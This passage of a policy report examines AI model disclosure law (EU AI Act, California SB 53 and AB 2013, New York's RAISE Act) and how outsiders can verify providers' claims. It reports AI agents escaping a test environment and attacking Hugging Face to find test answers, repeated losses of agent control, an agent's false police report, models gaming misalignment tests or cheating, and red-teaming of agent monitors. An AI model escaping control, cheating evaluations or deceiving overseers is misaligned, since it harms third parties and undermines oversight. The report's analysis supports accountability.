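None of the three remedies fully solves this problem. Redacting the names of sources removes what the owners need to know. A regulator with confidential access could look for illegal images and inspect licences, but the owners would still not know the sources. Delaying disclosure would give the courts time to settle the law, but might leave owners too little time to sue. Lawmakers have to decide whose interests come first, because the same information puts the company at risk and benefits the owners.

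Promises about safety can also add to a company's legal risk, as the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers shows. However, according to the California report, public standards and outside verification could reduce companies' liability by letting them show that they followed good practice. This is a reasonable hope for a careful company.

### The cost to small companies

Google can assign a whole team to a safety report, but a start-up with 20 employees may have to take engineers off its product to produce one. Providers must pay for the tests as well as the writing, and a small company has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

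The California report says that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and that governments can reduce the reporting burden by providing a simple way to report and avoiding duplicate requests. The first point holds only for companies that already test their models thoroughly; others would have to start. Still, two smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, outscored Google and OpenAI in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so being smaller doesn't prevent a company from being open.

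Outside testing can also save money. SpaceXAI relied on other organisations' evaluations for many of the coding and office-work results on its Grok 4.6 card. A small provider could do the same, although outside testers may be less interested in a little-known model.

Redaction and confidential sharing hardly reduce these costs, since the company still has to do the tests. More time would help somewhat. A shorter form for small companies would help more, provided that eligibility also depended on how dangerous the model could be. A start-up that releases a model capable of helping with a biological attack should still have to test for that capability.

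### Late and missing cards

Some of the best-known gaps have little to do with these six reasons. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental, but that label made little difference to the people already using the model. Protecting secrets doesn't explain the delay, since Google published the card soon afterwards.

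xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At least one potential customer did notice. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) remarked on the missing card while arguing that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok. xAI eventually published one. In August it published a safety policy, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reports that the company almost immediately violated it by releasing another model, Grok Code Fast 1.

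Both companies now publish much more. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on outside testing. But some users still got the model before the report. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that Google was giving the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google's report is dated October, and its public explanation of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared on 13 October. This limited release is easier to defend than the early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because security experts can look for weaknesses before more people use the model. Even if the public has to wait for the test results, the partners should receive them when they get access.

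SpaceXAI's record is less consistent. xAI organised its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, around two risks, malicious use and loss of control. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July. The newsletter *Model Drop* noted that the model had no card at launch, and the card SpaceXAI later published is dated 14 July. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day the model was released. Neither the 4.5 nor the 4.6 card has a section called "loss of control", though both include tests of honesty and of the tendency to flatter users.

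The company also seems readier to publicise safety results when they are good. In *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), SpaceXAI said it had run its widest range of pre-release tests yet and listed ten capability benchmarks, but it gave no safety scores. In September, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) said the new model was better at refusing dangerous requests than any other the company had tested. It gave safety figures, including that 3.3% of risky requests got through in the company's own cybersecurity test. This fits the unravelling argument's prediction that companies with good news disclose first, although two launches are too few to show a pattern. Cursor, SpaceXAI's partner in training its models, refers customers to an official card for Grok 4.7 that covers both capabilities and safeguards.

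Readers may need to recheck a model card published on launch day. Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for self-harm and honesty. It listed the corrections at the front of the card but didn't say there how much each score had changed. A phone company that had chosen the model on launch day would have needed its own copy of the original card to work out the differences.

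## What does the law require providers to disclose, and to whom?

The European Union and California require providers to disclose information about their models, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws override some reasons for secrecy but accommodate others by letting providers give much of the sensitive information to regulators in confidence. In the EU, the public gets little more than a summary of a model's training data. Companies that build on the model get technical details, and regulators can ask for test results. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They send reports on incidents and internal use only to the state. Neither the EU nor California requires providers to publish how accurate or reliable their models are.

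| Law | Covers | Disclosure | Recipient | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical file; information for integration; training-data summary | Regulators on request; downstream developers; the public | August 2025 (August 2027 for older models) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; extra detail on tests | Mainly the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | Same as Article 53 |
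| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries; incidents | The public for the first two, the state for the others | January 2026 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies generative AI for Californians | Training-data summary | The public | January 2026 | None of its own |
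| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Framework; transparency report; incidents | The public for the first two, the state for incidents | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Three documents for three readers in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and prepare three documents.

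The longest document that the EU AI Act requires of model providers is for regulators. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The document must also describe how the provider tested the model and the results. The provider must keep it up to date and hand it over if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it, but doesn't have to send it to anyone at release.

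Annex XII lists what providers must give downstream developers such as the phone company. The list includes the model's acceptable uses, release date and licence, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the software and hardware it works with, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include test results. Article 53 does require the information to give downstream developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the phone company could argue that it is entitled to failure rates. But the Act doesn't define "good understanding", and a provider could reply that a general description is enough.

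The third document is a public summary of the content used for training. In the Commission's July 2025 template, providers give the size of the data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or data generated by other models. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist could therefore learn that a provider had scraped a website that carries her book, but not whether it had taken the book.

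Providers of many open-source models are exempt from the first two documents if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still provide the public summary. If the phone company builds its assistant on such a model, Article 53 gives it no right to anything beyond what everyone can download.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which merges the two annexes into one document and marks who should receive each item. For example, information about energy use goes to regulators but not to the phone company. Signatories agree to keep each version of the form for ten years and to answer downstream developers' requests for more information, normally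 within 14 days. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test whether the model can be provoked into harmful behaviour as part of evaluating it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models. Annex XI also requires their technical files to describe the evaluation criteria, the results, and any internal or external testing that tried to defeat the safeguards.

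Under the code's safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. These documents come close to giving all the reasoning that a reader of a system card needs, from the harm to the decision to release. But signatories have to publish only summaries of them, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

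The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests show that it expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

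The Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers, so the phone company can contact the office if a provider refuses to give it the information listed in Annex XII.

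### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers a narrower group. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

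The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The law doesn't cover an assistant that cancels thousands of phone plans by mistake.

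The first duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- how it reviews those tests before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
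- how it responds to safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The company chooses its own approach. It could satisfy the duty on outside evaluators, for example, with a framework that describes very limited use of them. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, an earlier draft would have required a safety protocol that set out testing procedures "in specific detail". The enacted duty omits that phrase. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, though companies have often omitted changes when describing their revisions.

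Second, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

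From these reports, the phone company would learn whether the model supports Spanish and whether the provider allows it to be used for customer service, but not how often the model misunderstands requests in either language. A small frontier developer doesn't have to publish any test results.

The timing rule is also open to interpretation. Giving an outsider access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as "deploying" it, so a developer can send a model to a testing organisation before the report is ready. The rule is less clear for partners who both test a model and use it in their own work, such as the cybersecurity firms that received Gemini 4 before Google published its safety report. Whether giving them access counts as deployment would depend on the main purpose of that access.

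### What goes only to the state

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Some researchers recommend this kind of confidential sharing for internal models, but the law covers only summaries of assessments the company has made.

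SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a provider can be wrong about its model without penalty if it had some basis for its claim.

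Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, which is better for readers than a card that omits a subject without notice. They must also keep the original for five years, and the Attorney General may later want to see it.

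California's penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest providers. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million for companies of any size. A large provider might worry more about the bad publicity from an official finding than about California's fine.

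### Which incidents a provider has to report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's parameters without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

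The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

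These definitions are narrow enough that a law about frontier safety may not require a report on one of the best-known failures of control so far. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. The company concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Only the deception category could easily cover the attack, and that would depend on how the agents got past OpenAI's controls and what this showed about catastrophic risk.

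New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to have to be reported under the code than under California's law, if the EU's rules applied to the experimental model.

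If a phone company's assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, none of this helps the customer much. European data protection law would probably help more, because it normally requires the phone company to tell the authorities about a leak of personal data within 72 hours. But that duty falls on the phone company, and the model's provider may never publish anything about the leak.

Employees are another source of information about incidents. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a protected employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company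 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. These protections don't cover an engineer in another department who notices a problem, though California's general whistleblower law may help.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

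The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

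The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state still has to prove these allegations.

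The complaint's most important allegation for disclosure is that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been trivial, but an outsider who relied on OpenAI's public account could not have known about the others. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It says the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

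OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI has published a good deal about the attack, but that doesn't answer the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading, or explain the difference between 27 and 80.

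The choice of laws makes sense given the limits of SB 53. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, whereas California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much, but a company that repeats a misleading claim to many customers may violate the Unfair Competition Law many times. That law also isn't limited to catastrophic risks, so the state can use it against misleading statements about ordinary security.

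A provider can therefore face a lawsuit over a safety claim that no law required it to make. Some companies may respond by making fewer claims, but that wouldn't protect them entirely, since California also objects to what OpenAI left out.

Private groups are using the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. Public Citizen and two other groups joined the complaint in November. It refers to several attacks and losses of control, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order, not damages.

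Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and it said the same later in the dispute over its missing risk tiers. Nobody will rule on whether such an accusation is right unless the Attorney General takes it to court.

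### California's rule on training data

AB 2013, which California enacted in 2024, covers many more companies than SB 53. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if they came out in 2022 or later. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power and no general exemption for open-weight models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the 12 topics that the developer's summary has to cover:

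- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, in ranges or estimates where necessary
- what kinds of data they are
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
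- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

A company can count as a developer if it substantially modifies someone else's system, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. If the phone company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its old support chats and offers the result to Californians, it may have to publish its own summary and disclose there that the chats contain personal information. The EU is more lenient. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and fine-tuning on support chats would use a tiny fraction of that.

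AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't define how detailed it must be. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and sorts their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data. An illustrator can't tell from it whether OpenAI used her drawings. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

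### Can a state make companies disclose this?

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in late 2025. It relies on two parts of the US Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and xAI argues that the law forces it to talk about how it builds Grok. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and xAI argues that publishing them would destroy their value. It also considers the law too vague.

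The free-speech question depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which would require California to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California wants the much easier test that courts apply when a business must give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, as on a label. The state's lawyers argue that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports a relaxed test in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that such laws help the public make informed decisions.

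In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied an intermediate level of scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still had to publish their summaries. A ruling for xAI at this stage would only suspend enforcement of the law against xAI and would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

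Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers both of xAI's claims difficult to win. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries without apparent trouble. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show that its own would reveal something valuable that theirs didn't. It does help xAI that the law also covers models released before it existed, when a developer could reasonably have expected to keep its data sources private.

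California's best defence is that AB 2013 allows general summaries, which weakens xAI's claim that they give away secrets. But the more general a summary is, the less the illustrator learns from it. At the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is not clear from AB 2013.

The outcome could affect SB 53 too, because xAI wants courts to apply the easier test only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or form part of a commercial offer. Sokhansanj points out that this would call into question many other transparency rules, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and laws on finance and health. SB 53 is better protected against the trade-secret claim, since developers can redact their secrets. It may be more vulnerable on free speech, because an assessment of catastrophic risk contains judgements, unlike a plain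 fact such as a model's release date. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because those parts compelled the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California could reply that a company's tests for biological weapons are much less political, and that SB 53 requires the company to summarise assessments made under its own framework.

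xAI has not limited its objections to one state. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes that it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act in April 2026.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published a year after SB 53 passed, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues examine how to put that approach into practice. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose requiring companies to produce evidence first. Companies, which have most of the expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies would check their claims.

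This is a reasonable way to write a law when nobody knows which safety tests will still be useful in two years. But it depends heavily on verification, and SB 53 provides much less for that than for trust. The state receives summaries that the companies write and can punish false statements, but the Act doesn't empower it to test a model or inspect a company's records. The EU's AI Office can do both in certain circumstances, including by demanding access to a model through its programming interface or source code. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, who would have sent the Attorney General a summary of the findings, but the legislature removed this requirement.

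The OpenAI case shows why verification matters. California had to subpoena the company for information about unpublished incidents, and California says it received very little. The dropped audits would have begun too late to help in this case, but from 2030 they would have given California a yearly outside check on whether large developers followed their own safety protocols.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to do more. They want it to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think early decisions about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The fixed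 threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, can become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The Carnegie study discloses that two of its writers have since moved, one to Anthropic and one to the California office that receives the incident reports, and that one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are relevant to a study about how far to trust companies, though they don't discredit its argument.

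### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text closely follows California's SB 53, including its $500 million threshold for large developers. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York will still require faster incident reports than California and penalize repeated violations more heavily. It is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the fines, because its staff will have time to read what companies submit.

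Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, two years before California's would have begun. It uses the same computing threshold as California. A developer would then have to convince an outside auditor that it followed its framework, though how much this proves depends on what the auditor can see. Law firms have published different start dates for the law's other duties, so providers should plan from the statute's text.

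Federal law may eventually change all of this. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in what happens before release:

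- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models

If the government could block a release, it would no longer have to wait for a company to publish a misleading claim before acting. It would also need its own evidence about the model.

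None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so providers might have to satisfy both federal and state regulators. California's Office of Emergency Services can already accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own rule, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also violate SB 53.

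## How can outsiders check that a disclosure is true?

Outsiders can check a disclosure in five main ways, and how much they can learn from each depends largely on what the provider lets them see. Anyone can compare a provider's documents or repeat its public tests. The other three ways need the provider's cooperation or a law that compels it, such as those that give the EU inspection powers and will require annual audits in Illinois from 2028.

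The table ranks the methods from weakest to strongest. In the example, the phone company's provider claims that its model cancelled the right plan in 96% of 500 test chats.

| Method | Access needed | What it might reveal | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for consistency | Published documents | Another document gives a different figure | A false figure that the provider repeats everywhere |
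| Re-running public tests | The public model and the test questions | The model scores much lower when somebody else tests it | Training on the test questions; problems in unreleased models |
| Independent testing with special access | Early versions, versions without safeguards, the model's reasoning | The model does well only because a filter catches its mistakes | A provider that supplies a different version from the one it sells |
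| Review of the provider's own report | The unredacted report and the evidence behind it | The provider counted abandoned chats as successes | Records that the provider never handed over |
| Full audit of practices and records | Internal systems, records, training processes and staff | The provider ran the test five times and reported the best result | Staff who hide or forge records, unless the audit is deeper than any now possible |

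Outsiders still need the weaker methods of checking when a stronger one is available. A reviewer can confirm that a provider's argument is sound without running the model, so someone also needs to test the model.

### Checks that need no permission

Careful reading can show that a claim is unclear or implausible. For example, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward interpretation, that AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed, and calls it very unlikely. Readers can find reasons to doubt a figure this way, but they still can't work out the correct one.

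Outsiders also can't find a problem by reading disclosures if the provider hasn't noticed it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's earlier documents couldn't have revealed the gap, because the company didn't know about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, but only if one presumes that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't check by reading.

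Outsiders can check a provider's score on a public test by re-running the test. If their result differs by more than the margin of error, either the score is wrong or the test setups differ. Even if the results match, the model may lack the property the test is supposed to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on tests for misalignment, but their training may simply have taught the models to game those tests.

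Public tests also miss anything a company hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that they improved at the usual pace except for one jump, with Mythos. That argument fails once the data include unreleased models.

### Testing with special access

Providers sometimes give evaluators versions of a model, or information about it, that customers never get. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its filters and found a weakness that did not show in the finished product.

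METR could examine the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced before it answered. A model that deliberately did badly in tests would look less dangerous than it was, but its reasoning might reveal that it was doing so. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of the reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this, and found many instances of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But a dishonest company could have given the same answers, so METR had to trust OpenAI for this part of the check.

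Evaluators can also test a company's controls by attacking them. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and two people from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both tests found new vulnerabilities. Such tests are good at showing that a safeguard can fail, but even if three weeks of attacks had found nothing, a more patient attacker might still have got through.

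### Reviewing a provider's own report

A reviewer who sees the evidence behind a report can find mistakes that its readers can't. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before fully automating it.

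METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such work. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who saw only that METR agreed wouldn't know that Anthropic hadn't shown its conclusion to be true.

A review covers only what the company hands over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Reviewers can assess redactions if they get the report both with and without them, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). They can then tell readers whether the missing passages would change their understanding of the report, but they can't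 do this for a document they don't know exists.

### What a full audit would add

As Brundage and colleagues define it, a frontier AI audit means that outsiders rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and also evaluate how well its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. The evaluation is important because a company can accurately describe poor practices. Both verification and evaluation depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

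Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. If they tested only one component, they might draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a model could pass every safety test while the company left the model's parameters where a thief could copy them. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's results on its own measures.

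Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. By level 4, they could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so even the best audit available can't rule out that a company has deceived its auditors.

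They name four obstacles and suggest ways around each:

- quality: audits could turn into box-ticking, so a non-profit body should set standards and be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board polices financial auditors in the United States
- capacity: the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a drop in standards, which calls for an accreditation programme and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith
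- incentives: governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies
- technology: the two highest levels need research and early trials

Outside auditors' limited capacity looks like a serious problem. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to investigate a single question at Anthropic. A full audit would have to answer many such questions, and several leading companies would need one.

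Deep access also creates a security risk, because anyone who holds a company's secrets becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them.

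Several of the proposal's writers have a stake in it because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more fundamental objection. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that no settled standards exist to audit them against. She thinks the field first needs much more evidence, which outside investigators could help produce by forming hypotheses and testing them as scientists do. Her argument is convincing for loss of control, but it applies less to a claim such as "we monitor every internal agent", which an auditor could check now.

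### METR's investigation of Anthropic

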